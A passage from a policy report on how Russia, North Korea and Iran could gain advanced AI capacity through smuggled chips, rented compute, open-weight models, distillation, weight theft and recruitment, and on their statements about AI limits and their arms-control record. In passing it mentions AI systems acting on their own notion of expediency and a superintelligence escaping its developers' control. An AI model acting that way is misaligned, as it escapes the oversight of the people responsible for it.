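There are many smaller sellers. Yle identified more than 300 firms that had supplied Nvidia products to Russia, most of them only once. China had more of these firms than any other country, and others were in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. Sanctions lists work poorly against a firm that sells once, because the trade has moved to another firm by the time a government lists it. Some goods passed through the European Union. The head of the Finnish company Luminor faces charges, which he denies, over a shipment to a sanctioned firm in St Petersburg.

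Sellers are now offering Russians newer chips than the H100. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that the research firm WireScreen found that Runli, a Chinese reseller, had advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Russian customers in October 2026. Runli said the servers were in Malaysia and could go through Hong Kong. They would hold 640 chips, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, for a total of roughly 1,400 H100-equivalents. WireScreen could not confirm that any restricted Nvidia chip had reached a Russian buyer this way, and a reseller can advertise stock it doesn't have. On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to or moved within Malaysia and four other countries.

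Smuggling into China suggests how large such a trade can become. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information, an American technology publication, alleged that one network had diverted about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, thirty times as many as Shreya's H100s, but Reuters could not verify this. American prosecutors have accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting at least $510 million of servers to China, AP reported in *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Public records show only a small part of this trade. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS, an American research group, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, while Epoch AI has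 estimated that about a third of China's AI computing power is smuggled. Russia's documented imports are therefore probably an undercount too.

Russian buyers have to compete with Chinese buyers for the same smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of B300s, which sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026. A smuggler has little reason to sell one to Russia for less. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the Wall Street Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

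### Chinese chips and the queue for them

Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to Beijing with Putin in May 2026 and told Russian television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, the bank's AI model, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026). He did not name a manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes Huawei's Ascend 950 family as the most likely candidate because it is the most advanced that China makes.

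Sberbank would join a long queue for Huawei's chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion of Huawei's 950PR chips, and Alibaba and Tencent have also placed large orders. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026, but SMIC, which manufactures them, produces many defective ones and takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished processors. China's total supply of AI chips for 2026 was about 3.5 million, including a million made abroad, while demand was well over 5 million. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, said in the autumn that the company could not satisfy even its Chinese customers and had no plans to expand abroad, though it supplies a few foreign buyers.

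The queue for Huawei's chips matters less here because Russia would need so few. Huawei expected to produce about 1.6 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026, or some 4,400 a day. Ten thousand of them, which might double Russia's computing power, would be a little over two days' output. Because of commercial demand, Sberbank can't simply place an order and expect delivery, but the Chinese government could still tell Huawei to serve Russia first. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that it has.

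A delivery of Huawei's 950PR chips would let Sberbank serve more GigaChat users and free its Nvidia chips for training, but would add little training capacity directly. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for running models, in particular for processing a user's prompt before the model answers. The training version, the 950DT, was not due until the last months of 2026.

Gref said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones because Chinese companies were not limited in computing power, Kommersant reported. He has an interest in blaming a chip shortage, since he wants the chips. The Russian trade press also reports a shortage, and CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* describes a "microchip hunger" among Russian companies.

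Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Russia cannot afford to expand its computing power with Western chips alone. In his view, the defence industry can pay smugglers' prices for the chips in individual weapons but civilian technology companies cannot, which leaves China as the cheapest supplier. Russian firms have started turning to China. Tramplin Electronics sells a processor called Irtysh, based on a design by the Chinese company Loongson. Like the stranded Baikal chips, it is a general-purpose processor and of little use for AI training.

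### Renting computers abroad

A state can use chips without importing them, because a company can rent a cluster in another country and work on it over the internet. There is no well-documented case of Russia, North Korea or Iran renting a large cluster this way, but Chinese companies do it routinely. Tencent has an agreement with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, and Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, has discussed renting at least 8,000 of Nvidia's newest generation in Europe. Even if Tencent's chips were only as fast as H100s, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four months, compared with four years on the H100s that Shreya sold to Russia.

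Renting chips is getting harder. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. One operator in Singapore complained to the Financial Times that non-Chinese customers are hard to find outside the United States. A Russian company renting through a front firm in a third country would count towards the 51%, so an operator with idle chips might not look closely at who was paying.

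Rented computing power has two drawbacks for a holdout. The host can end the lease at any moment, leaving the state with only the models it has already trained. Paying is also difficult. To Vima reported that Russian bank cards no longer work abroad and that Russians go through intermediaries even for a ChatGPT subscription. A lease for thousands of chips would cost millions of dollars a month and involve far more checks.

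### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models give the three states most of the ability of the best AI systems at almost no cost. Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models, whose owners keep the parameters secret, by about a year in late 2024 and about three months in 2025. They also run on modest hardware. DeepSeek-V3 needs nine H100s to load, so two of the servers that Shreya sent to Russia could run it.

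If Gref is right that Russian models are six months behind Chinese ones, Russians can get a better model by downloading a Chinese one than by using Sberbank's. But training models at Sberbank gives Russia control over them and experience in building others, both of which would matter more if foreign companies stopped publishing their models.

Microsoft reported in October 2026 that two North Korean hacking groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, had used Artex in their attacks, according to Kim. Artex is an open, freely available program that lets AI agents carry out security tests. Kim considers open-source AI one of three outside channels through which North Korea gets AI technology, along with Russia and China.

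Under a halt, the gap between open-weight and closed models would stay the same unless a company later published a closed model or someone stole one.

### Copying from outputs

A developer can narrow that gap through distillation, which means training a model on a closed model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Russia, North Korea and Iran were not involved.

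Copying on this scale takes little computing power. A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of a training run at

F = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, D would be 1.6 × 10^10. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on them once would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the Monitored Threshold. Sixteen H100s could do it in about four days. The MIRI draft would let even a party do this without permission, provided that it started from a model it already had.

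A model trained on another model's answers usually learns to imitate the answers better than the reasoning behind them. The company that runs the original model can close the accounts used to collect its answers if it detects them, and the copier gains little once its own model is nearly as capable as the original.

### Stolen models and foreign experts

A state that stole a closed model's parameters would have the model's full abilities without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. The parameters are just data, and DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes fit on one hard disk.

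There is no publicly confirmed case of Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing the parameters of a leading closed model, but North Korea has the relevant skills. Its hackers stole from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and American authorities have moved to seize $1.2 billion linked to that theft. Its IT workers also use false identities to get remote jobs, which give them access to foreign companies' networks. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies, and that in one case an accomplice abroad had taken files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

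The workers and hackers mostly bring in money, but money alone doesn't solve North Korea's chip shortage. H100s sell for about $31,000 each, so $1.2 billion would buy about 38,000 of them, more than five times the highest earlier estimate for Russia. No one has been willing or able to deliver that many to North Korea, and running them would take about 54 megawatts in a country short of electricity. Stealing a model's parameters would avoid both problems, so an AI company may be a more useful target than a cryptocurrency exchange.

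During a halt, the best models would stop improving, so a state that stole one would catch up with the rest of the world and would not need to steal again. Companies would have to protect the same model files for as long as the halt lasted. If one of those models could do AI research, a single theft could restart the race.

Foreign researchers could bring a state knowledge of methods that leading companies have not published. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are between 3× and 10× a year, so if those methods were a year ahead of the published ones, they could make 8,000 H100s as productive as 24,000 to 80,000. The gain would be smaller if the methods worked only in very large training runs. Researchers could also develop new methods, so hiring them is the only one of these routes, apart from acquiring chips, that could take a state beyond what others have already built.

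Most known movement of specialists has been out of Russia. There is no published case of a researcher leaving a leading AI company to work for any of the three governments. Sanctions, low pay by Californian standards and the war make it hard to recruit for Russia, and recruiting for North Korea is harder still. Recruiting might get easier if a halt put thousands of AI researchers out of work.

### What the three states give one another

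Russian education minister Sergey Kravtsov visited Pyongyang in October 2026. *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) described the result as an agreement on AI, and other outlets used similar headlines.

The official accounts describe something smaller, with no mention of chips, access to Russian computers or joint training of models. The Russian ministry's statement lists artificial intelligence among the topics that Kravtsov and his counterpart, Ri Yong-chol, discussed, as an "exchange of experience" alongside the upbringing of children and the study of Russian, according to Sputnik's *Russia, North Korea Seeking to Deepen Cooperation in Education* (2026). North Korea's state news agency did not mention AI. The two sides signed a document providing for a Russian education centre run by teacher-training universities in Pyongyang and the Russian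 city of Blagoveshchensk, The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea, Russia discuss ways to expand exchanges in education* (2026). The document supplements a 2025 agreement, and AI was not among the fields listed when the two ministries signed that agreement, according to Sputnik's *Russia and North Korea Agree to Expand Cooperation in Education* (2025). Kravtsov's ministry is responsible for schools, while a separate one runs Russia's universities.

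A group of states that monitors sanctions reported in May 2025 that Russia had supplied North Korea with short-range air defence systems and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. Kim also cites a joint report by two American institutes, which raised the possibility that North Koreans sent to Russia's drone factory at Yelabuga could learn to mass-produce long-range drones. This help improves North Korea's weapons and may include AI, but it does not bring the country closer to training a large model.

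Russia could change that with a few servers. Thirteen of those that Shreya exported would hold 104 H100s, about 1% of what that route supplied. They would need only about 150 kilowatts and would bring North Korea to the Strict Threshold in about seven months. Russia would hardly miss them, but they would far exceed anything outsiders know North Korea to have. Russia's own shortage and the value of keeping a partner dependent are reasons not to give chips away, but Russia has accepted thousands of North Korean soldiers and may feel that it owes something in return.

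There is less evidence about Iran. Iran supplied Russia with drones, but there is no documented delivery of AI chips in return. Nvidia chips reach Russia through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which also trade with Iran, so the same middlemen could serve Iranian buyers, though it is unknown whether they do or in what quantities.

China and Russia have announced more cooperation on AI than they have delivered. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research, and in May 2026 he and Xi signed a joint declaration calling for closer cooperation on AI. On the day they signed it, Sberbank was still hoping to get Chinese chips.

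### What China could close

China controls more of these routes than any other country except perhaps the United States. By spring 2026 it supplied 90% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology of all kinds, up from about 80% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures in The Moscow Times' *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* (2026). The table assumes that China has joined a halt and enforces it at home.

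| Route | What the state gains | What China could close | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-exported Western chips | Capacity to train and run models | Sales by mainland and Hong Kong traders | India, Malaysia, Turkey and the Gulf |
| Chinese chips | Capacity to train and run models | Nearly all of it | Chips already delivered |
| Rented computing | The same capacity while the lease lasts | Clusters in China | Clusters in countries outside the halt |
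| Open-weight models | Abilities close to the best | New releases by Chinese companies | Every copy already downloaded |
| Copying from outputs | Abilities near those of the model copied | Access to Chinese services | Access to other countries' services |
| Theft of parameters | Abilities equal to the best | Little | Nearly all of it |
| Foreign researchers | New methods | Work abroad by Chinese citizens | Researchers from other countries |

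China could cut off the supply of its own AI chips more easily than it could stop the resale of Nvidia's. Huawei and a handful of other companies design the Chinese chips, so officials could check deliveries at the factories. Nvidia chips that enter China pass through many small dealers, and Chinese law does not forbid resale, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. If 1% of those were resold abroad, Russia or North Korea could get 10,000 cards. These cards are poorly suited to training large models but can run small ones.

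Beijing seems to have done little so far to enforce American export rules, and its officials often overlook smuggled Nvidia chips because Chinese companies need them. But China would itself be a party to a halt, and a Russian or North Korean superintelligence would endanger it as much as anyone. Cutting Russia off would also cost China little, since Russia takes only 2.7% of Chinese exports. Beijing might still hesitate to weaken a partner against Washington, particularly if it doubted that Russia could get far toward superintelligence.

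The Indian route would depend on the United States instead. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and American companies such as Dell sell servers containing them, so if inspectors followed new chips from the factory to a monitored building, traders in Mumbai or Kuala Lumpur would eventually run out of stock. That could take years, because chips already spread across dozens of countries would stay on the market until they wore out.

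The years before a halt may matter most, because a government that expects chip sales to stop has a strong reason to buy early. Shreya sent Russia some 8,000 H100s in only five months, and negotiations between Washington and Beijing over a ban would probably take much longer.

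## What the three governments say about limits on AI

None of the three governments has taken a public position on banning superintelligence. Russia came closest on 1 October 2026, when President Vladimir Putin addressed the debate over deliberately slowing AI research and said that nobody can stop technical progress. North Korea's leader talks about AI mostly as a way to improve weapons, and Iran's leaders have said more about being denied the technology than about its dangers.

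Statements are weaker evidence than chip imports. Speeches are not binding, and UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. Votes on resolutions are somewhat more informative than speeches, because a government has to vote for, vote against or abstain.

### Putin on leadership in AI

In September 2017, Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. He added, in a part people usually leave out when they quote him, that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. He said that if Russia took the lead, it would share its knowledge, as it shares nuclear technology.

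He revised the remark on 26 November 2026, in his speech at Sber's AI Journey conference. According to Pravda.Ru (2026), a Russian news site, he recalled his earlier words and said the situation had since changed dramatically. He said that owning the most advanced system was no longer enough, and that a country also had to reorganise its management, production and social services so that people and autonomous systems worked well together.

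In the simple model of the decision to race, this lowers V, the value of the prize, and so weakens the reason to race. But the leader of a country that is far behind has an obvious motive to say that coming first matters less than it used to.

In that speech, Putin proposed domestic limits. He wanted Russia to define which actions AI agents may not take without human supervision, and to introduce liability insurance for their mistakes. He also warned against excessive restrictions and attempts to block new technologies, and said Russia must set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of foundation models.

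That last demand would conflict with the MIRI draft, under which Russia could keep its own rules but would also have to follow those of the international Technical Body.

### The debate on slowing research

Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual Russian conference where he speaks to foreign and Russian experts, that people were discussing whether to slow research deliberately to keep technology under human control. He said history shows that technical progress cannot be stopped, but that people must understand its consequences, above all in warfare. The Russian broadcaster Channel Five reported the passage in *Путин: остановить технический прогресс нельзя* (2026). Putin added that AI systems had already made decisions based on their own idea of what was expedient, and that their role would grow.

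Taken literally, this is a prediction rather than a refusal. A government can expect a ban to fail and still sign it, especially if it loses little by signing. But a government that expects others to carry on in secret has less reason to stop. MIRI could reply that its draft stops only one line of development. Putin could therefore sign it without contradicting himself.

Putin's proposals focused more on the use of AI than on its development. He said it would be very good to work out rules for using AI in time, in the interests of all humanity, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT in *Путин: миру нужно своевременно выработать правила использования ИИ* (2026). Such rules would let developers build a superintelligence as long as they promised to use it properly, a promise they could not keep if the system escaped their control.

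Putin spoke most strongly about weapons. He told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov suspected a fault and was right. Putin said any algorithm would have treated the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike. He concluded that the limits on using AI in security are a question of humanity's survival.

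The Petrov story is an argument for keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch, which Russia could do without accepting any other limit on AI. Elsewhere in the speech, Putin came closer to the concern behind a superintelligence ban. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Выступление и речь Владимира Путина на форуме Валдай 1 октября 2026 года* (2026) quotes him listing loss of control over "launched technological processes" alongside war and environmental decline as a possible route to general destruction. In that sentence he was talking about technology in general and did not mention AI.

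Russia's envoy to the UN has said that Moscow sees no reason for additional limits on military AI. In April 2026, Putin held a Kremlin meeting on linking AI to national defence, where he demanded that Russia develop and train its foundation models without relying on foreign software libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Kommersant contrasted Putin's phrase about survival with Russia's stance on its own defence AI, implying that Moscow was not yet ready for serious limits.

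A government can believe that military AI threatens everyone and still refuse to limit its own first. Putin asked for an impartial professional discussion of modern warfare to preserve humanitarian rules and restrain the most destructive forms of conflict, but he offered no draft text, threshold or timetable.

### Votes on AI in weapons

The UN General Assembly has voted several times on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on them, and in 2024 it called for consultations in New York. Neither resolution banned anything. The table gives the votes for and against, and the abstentions.

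| Resolution | Result | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23), December 2025 | Adopted | Did not support | Did not support | Unconfirmed |
| Russian resolution on civilian AI, November 2026 (committee vote) | 79–57–42 | For | For | For |

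Russia objected even to more talks. Its diplomats argue that existing law is sufficient and that the subject belongs in a Geneva forum, which decides by consensus, so Russia can block any text. Discussion there has produced no treaty, and UN talks on regulating AI weapons have slipped to 2028, as 72news reported in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

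North Korea abstained in the first vote on autonomous weapons and voted against in the second, in the year it sent troops to fight for Russia. It and Russia were also the only states to vote against a separate 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain. North Korea may be following Russia's lead, but it also has its own reasons to oppose limits on weapons it wants. Iran abstained in both votes on autonomous weapons, as did China.

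Resolution 80/23 is closer to the subject of Putin's Petrov story. Its sponsors called for humans to keep exclusive control of nuclear command systems and for AI never to start a strike by itself. According to Pravda.Ru, no nuclear-armed state supported it, and the nuclear powers objected that its wording was vague and could restrict military development. That would include Russia and North Korea but not Iran, which has no known nuclear weapon.

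These votes do not identify future holdouts, because the United States and China, the likely leaders of a halt, also declined to support Resolution 80/23, and in 2025 the United States voted with Russia and North Korea against another resolution on autonomous weapons. The votes do show that Russia is far from accepting verified limits on AI that it considers militarily useful. Putin praised human judgement over nuclear launches less than a year after his diplomats withheld support from a non-binding text with the same aim.

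### AI and nuclear weapons at Shenzhen

For a few days in November 2026, it seemed possible that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders would agree to control the use of AI in nuclear command systems. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported, citing unnamed sources, that they might do so in Shenzhen. One source also said Beijing had suggested talks on nuclear transparency as an alternative to full negotiations on strategic stability.

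Dmitry Stefanovich, an arms control researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, told Lenta.ru that China had never shown any interest in nuclear transparency (*Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили*, 2026). He thought that working-level discussions at the UN were enough and that nobody was ready for serious transparency about AI in nuclear systems.

The public record of the Shenzhen summit bears him out. The three leaders met for 90 minutes on 19 November and issued a joint declaration that promised talks on nuclear risks and cooperation on energy supplies and UN reform, according to HeadTopics' *Xi, Trump and Putin Hold First Trilateral Summit in Shenzhen*. The White House statement repeated the long-standing statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but announced no concrete arms control agreement, according to Kang's *Trump,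 Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Neither account mentions AI in nuclear command.

Some newspapers, including the Free Press Journal in *APEC Summit 2026 In China* (2026), listed AI among the summit's topics, but the summit included many meetings besides the trilateral one. The only known result on military AI is an unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi that humans must take part in military decisions, and nothing indicates that Russia has joined it. The three leaders may have discussed AI in nuclear command privately, but there is no public evidence that they did so together and no published agreement.

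Russia is also holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI risk with the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Pravda.Ru reported, citing the Arms Control Association, an American group. Any promise made there would be hard to check because satellites can't detect software. Experts have suggested physical barriers, such as cutting launch systems off from any network that runs AI and passing intelligence data to commanders only through one-way links with a human operator. Other countries could trust that Russia had done this only if it let foreigners see part of its launch systems.

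### The campaign against an AI monopoly

Russian diplomats have been more active on civilian AI, where they present Russia as the defender of countries that don't lead in the technology. On 24 November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian resolution supporting two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Iran, China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru in *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

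The resolution's sponsors oppose letting a few companies and states monopolise AI, and they want wider access for developing countries. They left out military uses. CNews reported that Western governments objected most to the parts on sharing technology. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy, accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions and said the resolution's supporters did not want a few governments and companies to control their digital development.

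Vedomosti reported that 140 states supported China's 2024 resolution on AI cooperation, which Russia helped to draft and which had a similar message about access for poorer countries. Only 79 supported Russia's own resolution. Many governments that like the message apparently would not back it when Russia was the sponsor.

In October, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov made the same complaint about Washington replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He called the change a cause for concern and a departure from the principle that humans should keep control over significant decisions. He linked it to an American drive for dominance that would concentrate technology in a few hands and normalize "illegitimate unilateral sanctions", according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He said Russia wants cooperation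 based on the UN Charter, the sovereign equality of states and non-interference.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, so Alimov was objecting to the word, not to building a system better than humans at everything. Not all Russian officials share his objection. In late November, Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for investment, wrote on social media that Russia had the world's cheapest and most abundant energy "for SI".

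The complaint about monopoly matters much more for a halt than the complaint about the name, because the MIRI draft would leave the vetoes and most of the world's chips with the United States and China. Russia, North Korea and Iran have just voted for a text that opposes such a concentration. A government that wanted to refuse a halt could cite that text, and many other countries would sympathise.

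### Three readings of Russia's words

Russia may be seeking a say in international decisions about AI, trying to delay its rivals, or worrying about loss of control of AI. Each motive would lead it to respond differently to a proposed halt.

| Motive | What fits | What does not fit | Likely answer to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seat at the table | Appeals to sovereign equality; offers of joint projects; Putin's wish to continue the Shenzhen format | Russia has not offered limits on its own AI in exchange | Join if given a real say |
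| Delaying rivals | Attacks on monopoly; demands that leaders share technology | Putin dismissed the slowdown that would hold back the leaders most | Welcome limits on others and perhaps cheat |
| Fear of losing control | The Petrov story; human supervision of AI agents | Votes against talks on autonomous weapons; no new limits on military AI | Join if convinced that others will comply |

The main reason for Russia's position is its wish for a seat beside the United States and China. Its officials have made a point of describing it as their peer. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, told African journalists that Russia leads in AI alongside those two countries, with models perhaps 6 to 12 months behind. Dmitriev spoke of Chinese "and even American" interest in joint projects, including data centres. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports both remarks.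 Russia has about 1% to 5% of the computing power of a single American cluster, so it gains a good deal if others accept it as a leader. In Shenzhen, Putin also offered other Asia-Pacific governments cooperation on AI, on condition that it respected national sovereignty and protected data, as Life.ru reported in *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

If Russia wanted to delay its rivals, it should have welcomed the debate on slowing AI research, but so far it has not. A global slowdown would set back the American and Chinese companies far more than Sber. Putin could have endorsed a pause at Valdai with very little to lose, and it would have embarrassed Washington. He may have held back because a pause would also bind Russia's sovereign models, or because he thought nobody would comply. Demanding that the leading AI countries share their technology would help Russia catch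 up, but it would not slow them down.

Russia's government may fear losing control of AI more than its votes suggest. Putin raised the issue voluntarily, and he has proposed domestic limits on what AI agents may do alone. But most of the dangers he describes come from people, such as foreigners switching off a service, developers training programs on foreign values, or commanders trusting a faulty warning. RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, reported that at Valdai he also warned of a "digital totalitarianism" in which someone uses algorithms to make everyone alike. A halt would do little about any of these dangers, and a government that feared them would want its own models, which Russia is building.

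The three motives can coexist, and a speech meant for several audiences will reflect all three. So far, Russia has neither proposed a cap on training runs nor accepted foreign inspection of a data centre. Either step would change the evidence, even if the cap were self-serving or the inspection covered only one site.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's leaders speak about AI mainly in connection with arms production. *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Kim toured munitions factories in September 2026 and called for more production capacity and for modernising weapons through AI and automation. The five-year defence plan of February 2026 had already called for unmanned weapons with AI.

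These orders are weak evidence of how Kim would respond to a halt. A halt would not restrict such weapons, so he could probably join it and still carry out all of the orders. He might refuse because inspectors looking for clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents would need to enter laboratories and perhaps military sites. None of his known statements on AI deals with inspections.

North Korea's only visible contribution to the debate on governing AI is its sponsorship of the Russian resolution. It gave up nothing by signing, because the resolution doesn't cover weapons, and the wider access it calls for would benefit North Korea, whose scientists complain about sanctions. The great powers have not included North Korea in their own talks either. UA.News' *US, Chinese and Russian leaders announce lower nuclear risks* reports that Gary Dvorchak, managing director of the firm Blueshirt, told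 CNBC that the trilateral declaration on nuclear risks left North Korea out.

Iran's vote for the Russian resolution fits an older grievance. Sanctions have long kept Iran from buying technology, and its officials treat access as a right that stronger states withhold. The most relevant Iranian statement came before the recent war, in August 2024, when Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei told the new cabinet that Iran must master the deeper layers of AI instead of just using it. He warned that foreign powers might otherwise one day create an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and that Iran would need that agency's permission to use parts of the technology.

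The agency he described resembles the Technical Body in the MIRI draft, though he was not talking about superintelligence. He presented it as a threat that Iran should pre-empt by building its own capacity. Iran would view a proposed halt with the same suspicion, unless its present leaders see the matter differently.

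## Their record in arms control agreements

Russia, North Korea and Iran have usually joined the major weapons treaties that Washington supported, and each later broke at least one treaty in secret. Outsiders took 3 to 17 years to expose the violations. But all three also kept to some limits for years, mostly where inspectors could check them. These treaties are the closest precedents for a superintelligence ban, because a government that signs one gives up a possible military advantage and has to trust its rivals to do the same.

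### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and became one of three governments that keep its official text. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow has a veto.

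The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, just as Soviet leaders were expanding a secret weapons programme. They had recently set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat and the military's laboratories employed tens of thousands of people to prepare anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused Moscow of a leak from a military laboratory, but for years some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and ordered an end to the programme.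 A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

No country punished Russia for the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which violated the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits to suspect sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and foreigners never got into the main military laboratories. The US government still says Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

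The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for a superintelligence ban, because the Soviet Union was a founding member that could cheat in secret instead of refusing to join. The work was easy to disguise, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory use much of the same equipment, just as a data centre can run a chatbot or train a prohibited model. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, Soviet officials had no good way to find out that they were wrong.

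### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. The treaty let each side inspect the other's sites until 2001.

According to the United States, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. American officials raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. They later said they thought Russia had hidden the breach by testing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests of sea-launched or air-launched missiles at any range from a fixed launcher on land, so each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

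Russia replied that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaching the treaty by placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. Washington never published the tracking data behind its charge against Russia, so the public has to rely on American intelligence and the NATO governments that endorsed its finding in 2018. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

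The alleged tests began seven years after inspections ended. This timing fits the idea that Russia cheats when it isn't being inspected, but Russia also had another motive. Its officials had complained for years that the treaty barred Russia from having missiles that China and other neighbours were free to build. Russia might make a similar complaint about any country that stayed outside a halt.

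### New START

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Together they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement and status of their weapons. Both met the limits by the 2018 deadline.

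Russia and the United States paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. The State Department declared Russia in breach in January 2023. The next month Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. He promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data.

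It became harder to tell whether Russia was keeping that promise. The State Department later estimated that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but saw no significant activity above the limits. The Kyiv Independent quotes a much stronger claim from Trump, that the treaty "is being grossly violated".

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump never formally responded, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. He wanted a better deal that included China, which refuses to negotiate because it has far fewer warheads (about 600) than Russia and the United States (around 4,000 each). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Moscow declared that neither side was still bound by it.

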